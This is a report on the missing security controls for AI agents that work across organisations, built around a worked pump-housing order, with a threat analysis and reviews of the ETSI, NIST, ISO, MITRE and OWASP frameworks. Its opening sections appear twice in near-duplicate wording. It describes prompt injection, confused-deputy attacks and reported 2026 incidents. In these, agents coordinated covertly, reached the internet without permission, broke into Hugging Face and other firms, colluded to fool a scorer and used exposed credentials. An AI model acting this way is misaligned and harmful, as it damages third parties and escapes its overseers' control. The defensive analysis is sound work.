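# The missing security standard for AI agents that work across organisations

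## Agents, trust domains and what a security standard has to contain

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions, through software tools or other agents, towards a goal. Companies have begun giving agents work that involves other companies, such as negotiating with suppliers and booking freight. As of December 2026, no widely adopted standard sets mandatory security controls for dealings between agents of different organisations. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check, such as cancelling a compromised agent's credentials within five minutes. A requirement to "manage agent risk responsibly" is too vague to count.

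*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes new groups and specifications appearing almost weekly, with ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the ITU-T all working on different parts of AI standards. Even so, the nearest thing to an official set of security controls for groups of agents is still a plan. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a large catalogue of such controls, SP 800-53, and is adapting it to AI in a series of overlays, each a selection from the catalogue for one kind of system. Since an executive order of September 2026, US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists multi-agent systems as a proposed use case, but the only outline it offers is for predictive models.

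The frameworks companies already use don't provide the missing standard. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) describes two of the best known, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, as covering risk committees and documentation requirements. Neither includes technical controls such as checking the parameters an agent sends to a tool or testing whether a group of agents stays contained.

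In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents to meet across company boundaries more often as partners, customers and suppliers adopt them. Such meetings are still uncommon. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that few organisations connect agents to each other on purpose. In the closest cases, the agent usually deals with a person at the other company. Pactum's agents negotiate within set limits with people who represent Walmart's suppliers. HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates by phone and email for DHL, Ryder and Flexport, mostly with human carriers.

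But a supplier can change that at any time, without asking permission, by putting an agent behind the same email address, and the buyer may not find out. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can believe it governs every agent in a system when the person it thinks it's dealing with has handed the job to a program. So the number of deliberate agent-to-agent deployments probably understates how many companies need the controls.

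### Agents and trust domains

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. Reid and colleagues describe the model as planning a step, acting through its tools, observing the result and repeating the process. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. That software is very important for security because a check placed there is enforced regardless of what text the model produces.

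*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other firms, treats agents as more like ordinary software. It defines an agent as a workload, meaning a piece of running software, that repeatedly calls a language model and various tools until it reaches a stopping condition. If that's right, much of what engineers already know about identifying and restricting software applies to agents too. I think it's mostly right, with the large exception that an agent, unlike an ordinary program, can change what it does because of a sentence in a supplier's email.

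## Agents, trust domains and what a security standard has to contain

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions towards a goal, and carries them out through software tools or other agents. Companies have begun giving agents work that involves other companies, such as negotiating with suppliers and booking freight. As of December 2026, no widely adopted standard sets mandatory security controls for dealings between different organisations' agents. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check, such as cancelling a compromised agent's credentials within five minutes.

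*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes new groups and specifications appearing almost weekly, with ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the ITU-T all working on different parts of AI standards. But the closest thing to an official set of security controls for groups of agents is still only planned. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI through a series of overlays, each a selection of controls for one kind of system. The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists multi-agent systems as a proposed use case, but the only outline available there is for predictive models. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is what US agencies have had to call AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

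The frameworks that companies already use are no substitute for the missing standard. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) describes two of the best known, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, as providing risk committees and documentation requirements. Neither includes technical controls such as checking the parameters an agent sends to a tool or testing whether a group of agents stays contained.

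Agents from different companies rarely meet today, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, expect such meetings to become more common as partners, customers and suppliers adopt agents. When they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose. In the closest cases, an agent usually deals with a person at the other company. Pactum's agents negotiate within set limits with people representing Walmart's suppliers. HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates for DHL, Ryder and Flexport, mostly with human carriers.

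But a supplier can put an agent behind the same email address without asking permission, and the buyer may not find out. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can believe it governs every agent in a system when its customer or supplier has handed the job to an agent. So a count of deliberate agent-to-agent deployments probably understates how many companies need the controls.

### Agents and trust domains

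An agent differs from a chatbot because it runs in a loop. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result and repeats. Ordinary software surrounds the model, turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. That software matters a great deal for security because a check placed there can remain effective regardless of what text the model produces.

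*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other firms, treats agents as more like ordinary software. It describes an agent as a workload, meaning a piece of running software, that repeatedly calls a language model and various tools until it reaches a stopping condition. If that is right, much of what engineers already know about identifying and restricting software also applies to agents. Some of it doesn't, because an agent, unlike an ordinary program, can change course in response to a sentence in a supplier's email.

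A multi-agent system is several agents that exchange messages or hand each other work. Reid and colleagues use a slightly broader definition that includes any channel through which one agent affects another, including a folder of files that both read and write.

A trust domain is the set of systems whose identities and permissions come from one authority, usually one organisation. The term comes from work on software identity. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines it as a group of systems that share security controls and policies, and ties each domain's name to the internet domain name of the organisation behind it.

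Suppose a manufacturer runs two agents, one that tracks stock and one that buys parts. The same authority issued both sets of credentials, so each agent's software can check the other's. One security team reads the logs from both agents, and the same managers can lower a spending limit or switch either agent off. If the stock agent reports a shortage that doesn't exist and the buying agent orders parts to cover it, someone at the company can trace the error, cancel the order if it hasn't gone out yet, and fix the fault.

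Checking credentials is harder when the second agent belongs to another company. A credential is a signed statement, and checking the signature requires the issuer's public keys or certificates, which engineers call trust anchors. *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, says that a party without the issuing domain's trust anchors can't validate the credential. Salowey and colleagues require a secure way of obtaining those anchors, but their document doesn't specify which one to use.

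Each company's logs and monitoring also stay within that company. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity.

The loss of a common manager may be the most serious problem. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000, notices during a negotiation lasting several days that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its own system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. This would be a minor inconvenience within one company, but a seller at another company may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer's practical recourse is then a dispute process.

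One organisation may have several trust domains, for example for different departments, and the identity problem then arises within the organisation too. An executive can order those departments to exchange keys and share logs, but can't order another firm to do so.

### One order, two crossings

One example shows most of the difficulties. A manufacturer needs 400 pump housings by the 14th. Its buying agent orders them from a supplier's sales agent, which accepts the order and then books delivery through a carrier's agent.

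The order crosses a boundary between organisations twice. First, the manufacturer's buying agent sends the supplier a quantity, a price and a delivery address. Then the supplier's sales agent passes the address and the date to the carrier. The carrier sends a truck to the manufacturer because of an instruction that began with the buying agent, but the manufacturer and the carrier never deal with each other directly, so the carrier has to rely entirely on what the supplier tells it.

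Two protocols would probably carry much of this traffic. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect an agent to tools and data, so the sales agent might use it to look up stock in the supplier's database. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google proposed, is a common way for agents to find each other and delegate tasks. Under A2A, the supplier publishes an Agent Card describing the sales agent's abilities, address and login requirements, and the buying agent's software reads the card before placing the order.

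The two crossings may also differ in kind. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by the minimum governance that the parties share. If the manufacturer and supplier have a standing contract that defines "delivery" and "authorised" and sets out who settles disputes, their agents work under what the Australian report calls federated governance. If the sales agent goes to the open internet and picks a carrier it has never used, the parties share no framework, and the sensible default is distrust. Controls that rely on a standing contract would work for the first crossing but not the second.

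### Five things that people call standards

Suppose the supplier tells the manufacturer that its sales agent "meets the standard". What the manufacturer learns from this depends on which kind of document the supplier means.

The supplier might cite a list of risks, such as the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. The manufacturer would then know only that someone at the supplier has read about the risks, because a list of risks contains no requirements to conform to.

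The standard might be voluntary guidance. Singapore's government has issued a governance framework for agents, and Australia's signals agency and its Five Eyes partners have published advice on adopting them. The report by Reid and colleagues is also voluntary guidance. They list several controls for each failure but expressly decline to prescribe any, because they think the right choice depends on the use. That is sound for an organisation weighing its own risks, but less help to the company on the other side of the deal, which needs to know which controls its counterparty picked.

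A technical protocol like A2A specifies the format and sequence of messages so that two systems can work together. An agent can follow such a protocol exactly and still send a fraudulent order.

A control set is a list of controls for an organisation to apply together. If the supplier meets one, the manufacturer can read the list to see which controls are supposed to be in place. NIST's planned overlays will be control sets.

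Certification is an assessor's finding that an organisation or product meets a set of requirements, so it is only as useful as those requirements. A supplier can be certified to ISO 42001 and still run a sales agent that follows instructions from anyone. AIUC-1, a newer framework written for agents, is more technically detailed. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research lab on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Help Net Security in March 2026 that it was still in early adoption. Koyejo also acknowledged that no large long-term study has yet compared incident rates at companies that follow technically specific frameworks and companies that rely on broader governance. The case for detailed controls therefore rests more on reasoning about how attacks work than on measured results.

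What companies lack for the pump-housing order is a control set, with tests good enough for a certificate to mean something.

### Two senses of "mandatory"

Technical specifications mark their requirements with a few capitalised words, which Bradner (1997) defined for the IETF in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows an exception when someone has a valid reason and has weighed the consequences. Northwestern University's *Requirement Levels* page repeats these definitions.

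Kasselman and colleagues write that an agent's credentials SHOULD be short-lived and MUST include an expiry time. A sales agent whose credential expires in 2036 satisfies the MUST, and it also satisfies the SHOULD if its owner has a good enough reason on file. An assessor can fail a company for breaking a MUST. When a company departs from a SHOULD, the assessor can only ask for the reason and judge it, so a control set made up mainly of SHOULDs is effectively guidance.

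Even a MUST binds only those who claim to follow the document. For now the MUSTs in this draft bind hardly anyone, because an IETF working group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' text and replaced it with its own version, and the IETF lets people cite such drafts only as work in progress.

"Mandatory" has two senses, and people who argue about standards often confuse them. A control is mandatory for conformity if a company can't truthfully claim to meet the standard without it, though the company is free to make no claim. A control is mandatory in law if a legislature or regulator requires the company to have it, whether or not the company claims to meet the standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) separates the two by defining a standard as a specification with which compliance is not compulsory. Compliance is voluntary even for a harmonised standard, which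 a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request to help apply a particular EU law.

A control set can be mandatory in the first sense without a law. The manufacturer could refuse to buy from suppliers that don't conform, and to a supplier that depends on its business, this would feel much like a legal duty. A law that requires companies to secure their agents works badly without a control set to refer to, because each company has to guess what would satisfy it.

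### What a complete standard has to settle

Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it is still unresolved who or what is on the other end of an agent's transaction, and how anyone would confirm it. A standard should start with that question, but to cover the pump-housing order it has to answer five more.

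1. Who is the agent? The supplier has to establish that the order comes from the manufacturer's buying agent and not from a program using its name.
2. What may it do? The buying agent has a spending limit, and the supplier needs some way to know that the order falls within it. The sales agent then needs authority to arrange a delivery to the manufacturer's site, and presumably no authority to do anything else there.
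3. How does the receiving side treat its messages? The carrier's confirmation might contain a line telling the reader to redirect the shipment. An agent that receives such text as data and follows it as an instruction has fallen to prompt injection. Kasselman and colleagues divide the management of an agent's identity into eight components, from identifiers to compliance, and none of the eight deals with the content of messages.
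4. What does each side record? The same draft has a minimum list that includes the agent, the person or system it acted for, the action, the decision to allow it and the time. Three companies would also have to keep those records in a form that lets an investigator put them together.
5. How does anyone stop it? If the manufacturer withdraws the buying agent's authority at ten in the morning, the supplier and the carrier need to know when they must cease acting on it. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients of such a notice to enforce it "without undue delay", which is hard to hold a stopwatch to.
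6. How does an outsider test conformity? Kasselman and colleagues leave compliance criteria out of scope because these vary by deployment, industry and jurisdiction. Within one company that's reasonable, since the company can audit itself against its own policy. The manufacturer can't audit a carrier it has never dealt with, and has to rely on a test that someone else has run.

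## Listing what can go wrong when agents from different organisations work together

Anyone writing a control set for the pump-housing order first needs a list of what could go wrong. Security engineers make these lists by threat modelling. They draw the system's components and the data that moves between them, mark every point where data passes from one party's control to another's, and ask what an attacker or a faulty component could do there. Many use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

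Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argued that STRIDE and five other established methods overlook threats from interactions between agents, such as collusion on prices. Huang proposed MAESTRO, a method for finding threats within and between seven layers of an agent system, from the AI model up to the marketplace where agents meet. Two months later, OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) used MAESTRO to apply OWASP's existing list of agent threats to systems with several agents.

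A community project called agentic-threat-modeling has turned OWASP's guide into a ten-step playbook. The analyst describes the business purpose, the architecture, the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and the assets worth protecting before listing threats and planning defences. In the pump-housing example, the trust boundaries are the two points where the order crosses between organisations.

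With this method, even a careful analyst can list threats that never happen. The worked examples in OWASP's guide are plausible scenarios, not records of incidents, according to agentic-threat-modeling's *Case Studies*. In 2026, though, AI developers disclosed several real incidents.

### Agents that attacked outside companies in 2026

These cases are unusually well documented, and in each of them one organisation's agents harmed another organisation. But none of the agents was buying or selling anything. Their developers, or outside testers, were measuring how well they could hack, usually with some of the normal safeguards switched off.

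OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the worst incident. Agents working on separate hacking exercises at OpenAI found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the exercises. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

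Hugging Face wasn't the only victim. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services. By early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), though Hugging Face remained the most severe case. In one case, OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German software developers' wiki that they had permission to read but not to write to, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI then kept quiet about the incident for weeks.

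After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists six runs in which its Claude models broke into real systems at three organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in. One of the three was a security company that was not a target. It was affected because Claude published harmful software during an exercise, and the software ran on 15 outside systems, including one of the company's.

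Errors involving one supplier let three developers' models attack outside organisations. The supplier, Irregular, tests models for hacking ability, and all three of Anthropic's incidents involved its test environments. The models had internet access even though Anthropic's prompts said they didn't, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew until Anthropic investigated. OpenAI (2026) traced a break-in at a real website to a misconfiguration at Irregular. Meta also traced a breach of another company's systems to a misconfiguration there, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

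The incidents show that the organisation harmed may have no contract with the agent's operator and may not know that the agent exists. They don't show how often a buying agent would misbehave, because OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Regulators have noticed, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission could open formal investigations that month.

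### Impostors and mistaken identity

Suppose a fraudster sets up a sales agent under the supplier's name and collects the manufacturer's payment. Inside one company, an impostor would need a credential from the company's issuer. When the agents belong to different companies, the buying agent may have to find its supplier through a directory run by a third company. Huang's list of threats includes tampering with such a directory and publishing false descriptions of what an agent can do.

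Repudiation also gets harder to deal with. If the order was a mistake, the manufacturer can deny that its agent ever placed it, and the supplier has only its own logs to prove otherwise. Within a single company, nobody gains much from such a denial because the company bears the loss either way.

An agent can mistake one company for another even when no one is trying to deceive it. In one of Irregular's exercises, the fictional target shared its name with a real web domain, and Claude attacked the real company in four runs. The website that OpenAI's model broke into was also attacked because of a coincidence of names. A buying agent that looks up its supplier by name could similarly send a purchase order to the wrong company.

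### Instructions inside messages

A supplier's quote might contain an instruction for the buying agent to accept the price without comparing it with others. Engineers can limit which of their own systems write to an agent, but the buying agent has to read what suppliers send to get the price and delivery date. An honest supplier may also pass on an instruction it didn't write if an attacker has already compromised its sales agent.

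This threat has a precedent. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an outside email trigger the release of confidential data without any action by the user.

The measured success rate of such attacks depends heavily on who is attacking. In hijacking tests that NIST reported in January 2025, the success rate against a single agent rose from 11% to 81% when the testers used new attacks. Models have changed a great deal since, so neither number describes a current agent. The gap still matters for designing conformance tests, because an agent can pass against known attacks and fail against new ones. Chhabra and colleagues cite a similar result, in which attackers who adapted their methods got past eight different defences about half the time.

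Attacks that arrive through another agent may work even better. The same survey cites an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4% of the agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and 100% to attacks that exploit one agent's trust in another. The sample was probably small, since 94.4% equals 17 out of 18, and a vulnerable agent may not fall for an attack every time.

Newer work has moved towards live systems. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) summarises *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking working agents and wrote up sixteen case studies. The researchers attributed the failures more to the combination of language models with memory, tools and delegated authority than to the models themselves. Case studies like these show that an attack is possible. They don't give the rate at which a planted instruction would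 spread from the carrier's agent to the supplier's and on to the manufacturer's, so anyone designing a control set has to assume that it can spread.

### Borrowed authority

The supplier's sales agent can probably look up every customer's prices, since it needs them to write quotes. The manufacturer's buying agent can't look them up, but it can ask the sales agent what a rival pays for the same pump housing. If the sales agent looks up the price and answers, it has become a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. No one has stolen a password, and the supplier's database log shows only accesses that the sales agent was entitled to make.

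Inside one company, the database can check the permissions of whoever made the original request. An outside buyer usually has no entry in the supplier's permission system, so the database can only check the sales agent's permissions, which are much broader.

Something like this happened during the Hugging Face attack. One agent concluded in its written reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no right to authorise anything. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. Some did refuse, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data, but a company can't rely on its counterparty's agent to do the same.

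### Authority that grows along a chain

The manufacturer authorises one delivery to one site. The supplier, to save trouble, tells the carrier's agent to arrange "whatever the delivery needs". The carrier's agent then books a crane, charges it to the manufacturer's account and requests a gate pass for the week. Each step looks reasonable to whoever took it, but the carrier's agent ends up using powers that the manufacturer never gave to anyone.

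Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, describe the single-company version, in which an agent meant to check work accidentally inherits permissions and starts doing the work itself. An administrator there can compare the permissions the company meant to give with those the agent has. In the three-company version, the manufacturer knows what it granted and the carrier knows what its agent did, but neither can see the supplier's loose wording. Differing rules make this worse. Hacker Noob Tips' *Navigating the Labyrinth*, an unofficial summary of OWASP's guide, lists bypassing permissions through chains of agents that follow different authorisation models as a threat.

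An agent can also obtain credentials that nobody delegated to it. During tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model used an access token that an agent built on another developer's model had left publicly exposed. The institute recorded 19 events in which agents exceeded the scope of its tests, two of which involved OpenAI's model.

An instruction's meaning can drift, just as its authority can. "Needed by the 14th" may reach the carrier as "ship by the 14th", so the housings arrive late even without an attacker.

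### Confidential data passed onward

The buying agent might explain the rush by mentioning that the pumps are for a product launch in March. The sales agent forwards the whole message to the carrier, which also works for the manufacturer's main competitor, even though the carrier needs only an address, a date and a weight.

When this kind of leak stays inside one company, the company can delete the copies once it finds them. Here the manufacturer has no contract with the carrier, can't search its systems, and may never learn that the message went there. An attacker could also use prompt injection to steal the information deliberately, but an agent can leak it just by trying to help. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it.

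### Failures and collusion that no single party can see

A false shortage report from the manufacturer's stock agent does more damage once the resulting order reaches other companies. The buying agent orders 4,000 housings instead of 400, the supplier's sales agent buys extra metal, and the carrier's agent reserves more trucks. The supplier and the carrier respond sensibly to the messages they received, and neither can see the error behind them.

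Collusion is even harder to spot. If three suppliers' agents settle into quoting the same high price, the manufacturer's records show only the quotes, not how the agents arrived at them. An attacker can also split a forbidden job among several agents so that each part looks acceptable by itself. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found that OWASP's guide omits this threat.

Even a company that holds all the records can miss such failures. One OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what it meant. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company didn't find it in its own transcripts until late July. Three companies that each held a third of the records would presumably do worse. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel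 Sharing* that more than 120 technology organisations have backed a confidential exchange for reports of such failures. The exchange was still a proposal in August.

### What OWASP's guide left out, and what has since happened

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared OWASP's guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed 17 additional threats. They judged that the guide covered seven of these in part and ten not at all. They ran no new experiments and used examples only as illustrations, because they say they aim to anticipate whatever is mathematically or physically possible without waiting for incidents. In August 2025 it was reasonable to call most of the list hypothetical. The table compares the seven partly covered threats with what OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research have reported since.

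| Threat | What OWASP's guide lacked | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | Tasks that change as agents pass them on, with no attacker | Close: some OpenAI agents dropped their own tasks to serve the group |
| Spreading errors | One agent's false output that others accept and build on | Close: agents shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI scored the exercise, and kept attacking because of it |
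| Collusion | Agents that cooperate to pass checks | Yes: agents worked together for days to fool the scorer |
| Misreporting | Legitimate agents that overstate their success to other agents | No clear case |
| Shared backdoors | Hidden features in a model that let its copies coordinate | No clear case |
| Insider attacks | Agents that turn on other agents in their own system | Partial: agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems |
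| Manipulating software maintainers | AI-written pressure on the people who look after shared code | No: one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner for access, and another rejected the idea |

Covert coordination, one of the ten threats that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found entirely missing, now has the strongest evidence of all, because the message board was an example of it. Another of the ten is less dramatic but matters to anyone writing controls. They warn that security filters can cause failures by removing context that the receiving agent needs. A filter that strips anything resembling an instruction from the supplier's messages might also strip "do not stack these pallets".

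The evidence of coordination comes from a single developer's agents, most of them copies of one model working on the same set of exercises. Rival companies' agents have different goals, which ought to make coordination harder. But they may still be copies of the same model, because many companies buy from the same few developers, and the manufacturer cannot easily find out which model its supplier uses.

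## Checking what existing AI security frameworks cover

Governments, standards bodies and nonprofits have already published many documents on securing AI, so anyone writing a control set for the pump-housing order should first check which threats they cover. The five that come up most often are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and the baseline security requirements from ETSI, a European standards body. All five can help a company secure its own AI, but none sets specific, checkable requirements for two companies whose agents deal with each other.

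### How to compare a framework with a threat list

Analysts usually check coverage with a grid that has threats as rows and frameworks as columns. For each cell, they find the passage in the framework most relevant to the threat and rate how much it would help. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) is the largest such exercise for groups of agents. It rates 16 frameworks against 193 threats, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate, indirect coverage and 3 for direct and specific mitigation. A framework "covers" a threat if it scores at least 2.

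When two organisations are involved, the analyst has to supplement a score like this by asking which organisation must act and whether an assessor could check that it did.

In the crane example, the carrier's agent books a crane because of the supplier's loose instructions. A framework that advises companies to give agents only the permissions they need is relevant to this case, so it probably earns a 2. The manufacturer can follow the advice by authorising only one delivery, and the supplier can follow it by restricting what its sales agent can do in the supplier's own systems. The carrier's agent still books the crane, because nobody had to limit the authority that the supplier passed on. To earn a 3, a framework would have to tell the supplier to pass on no more authority than it received, and tell the carrier to refuse anything beyond that.

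### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the easiest of the five to check because it consists of numbered provisions. Many use "shall", which is ETSI's word for a requirement. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models, and it assigns duties to the developers of AI systems, the organisations that operate them and the custodians of their data. A companion document explains how to assess conformity. The standard is close to a usable control set for a single company.

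Some people want to use the standard for agents too. ETSI (2026) scheduled a talk at its October security conference titled "setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". But the standard has no provision on one agent dealing with another, so a company has to adapt the general provisions. The table does this for the threats to the pump-housing order.

| Threat | Nearest ETSI requirement | What is missing between companies |
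|---|---|---|
| A fraudster poses as the supplier's agent | Do due diligence on external providers | A check on the identity of each agent that makes contact |
| The carrier's message contains a planted instruction | Design systems to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs | A rule for messages from other agents, or a test of it |
| The sales agent looks up a rival's prices for the buyer | Limit the AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs | A check on whom the request is for, since the sales agent does need those prices |
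| The carrier's agent books a crane | The same limit on permissions | A limit on the authority that one company passes to the next |
| The supplier forwards the launch date to the carrier | Protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | A limit on what an authorised recipient may forward |
| A false shortage spreads through three companies | Log system and user actions | A common log format and a duty to share the records |

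The provision on external providers comes closest to covering other organisations. A company that works with an external provider must assess it, and should ensure that it also follows the standard. ETSI doesn't define "external provider", and a firm that sells pump housings may not be one. Even if it is, the carrier works for the supplier, not the manufacturer, and the clause that could extend the requirements to the supplier's own providers is only a recommendation.

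ETSI's list of roles has a similar gap. Its end-users are employees and consumers, so another company's agent isn't one. The agent might be an "affected entity", a group that includes autonomous systems. ETSI says developers and operators should support affected entities during and after a security incident. This would give the carrier some help after something went wrong, unless the supplier had a good reason to withhold it.

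### NIST and ISO: managing risk inside one organisation

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, a company decides who is responsible, works out what could go wrong, assesses how serious each risk is, and responds. NIST recognises that a system's interactions with other AI systems can create risks. A manufacturer that follows the framework should therefore notice that its buying agent deals with a stranger's agent, but it has to work out for itself how to respond.

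NIST is revising the framework, but the only changes it has described won't help secure agents that work across organisations. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

NIST adds detail through profiles, which apply its *AI Risk Management Framework* to a particular technology or sector. The framework's project page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile. The generative AI profile is more concrete than the framework itself, with instructions to vet third-party components and test for weaknesses such as prompt injection. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, it has no controls for verifying trust along a chain of agents.

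The US government has newer guidance specifically about agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity and coordinating with affected parties. These would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, although the agencies think companies deploying such agents may find it useful too. It defines an incident as significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. This definition excludes a common kind of failure, such as when an adversary plants an instruction that makes the supplier's sales agent redirect a shipment.

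*Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which a company runs its AI.

Two companies can both have a good process and reach opposite decisions. The manufacturer might decide that its agent should reject any message without a signature. The supplier might decide that signatures cost too much for orders under $50,000, write down its reasons and review them every year. Both would have managed their risk in an orderly way, but their agents couldn't do business on those smaller orders. Neither company would have learned of this conflict from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

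### MITRE and OWASP: cataloguing attacks

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. According to Nguyen and colleagues, ATLAS lists 14 tactics, such as reconnaissance and stealing data, with specific techniques, real cases and suggested mitigations for each. The spring 2025 release added 19 techniques. Some of these apply directly to agents, including impersonation and planting false documents where an AI system will look them up. ATLAS also documents Morris II, a self-replicating prompt that can spread between AI systems.

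The supplier's security team could use ATLAS to plan tests of its sales agent. ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so it would help much less with failures that have no attacker, such as "needed by the 14th" turning into "ship by the 14th". Its mitigations are also advice to defenders about their own systems, so the manufacturer can't cite one as something the supplier is obliged to do for it.

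The OWASP list is the only one of the five written specifically for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines one of its risks, identity and privilege abuse, as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials. Another is insecure communication between agents, where a lack of authentication or protection lets an attacker forge messages. When OWASP (2025) published the list, it insisted that the risks were not theoretical and tied several to real incidents. An example of the communication risk is "agent session smuggling", in which a rogue agent exploits another agent's trust in an A2A session to keep a conversation going over many turns.

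The Top 10 belongs to a larger set of OWASP documents that does recommend controls, including signed messages, strict message formats, single-use values that stop an attacker from re-sending an old message, and a policy check before an agent uses a tool. Most of these would help with the pump-housing order. But the manufacturer gains little from signing its messages if the supplier doesn't check signatures or hasn't agreed whose keys to accept, and OWASP's recommendations don't oblige the supplier to do either.

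### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues started from a technical description of multi-agent systems that ran to 86 chapters. They prompted an AI model to look for threats in each component and connection, which produced about 1,700 candidates. The list they used for scoring has 193 main items in nine categories:

- data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation (34 items each)
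- the coupling of agents to tools (21)
- identity and provenance (19)
- memory poisoning and workflow architecture (16 each)
- timing and monitoring (12)
- injection (7)

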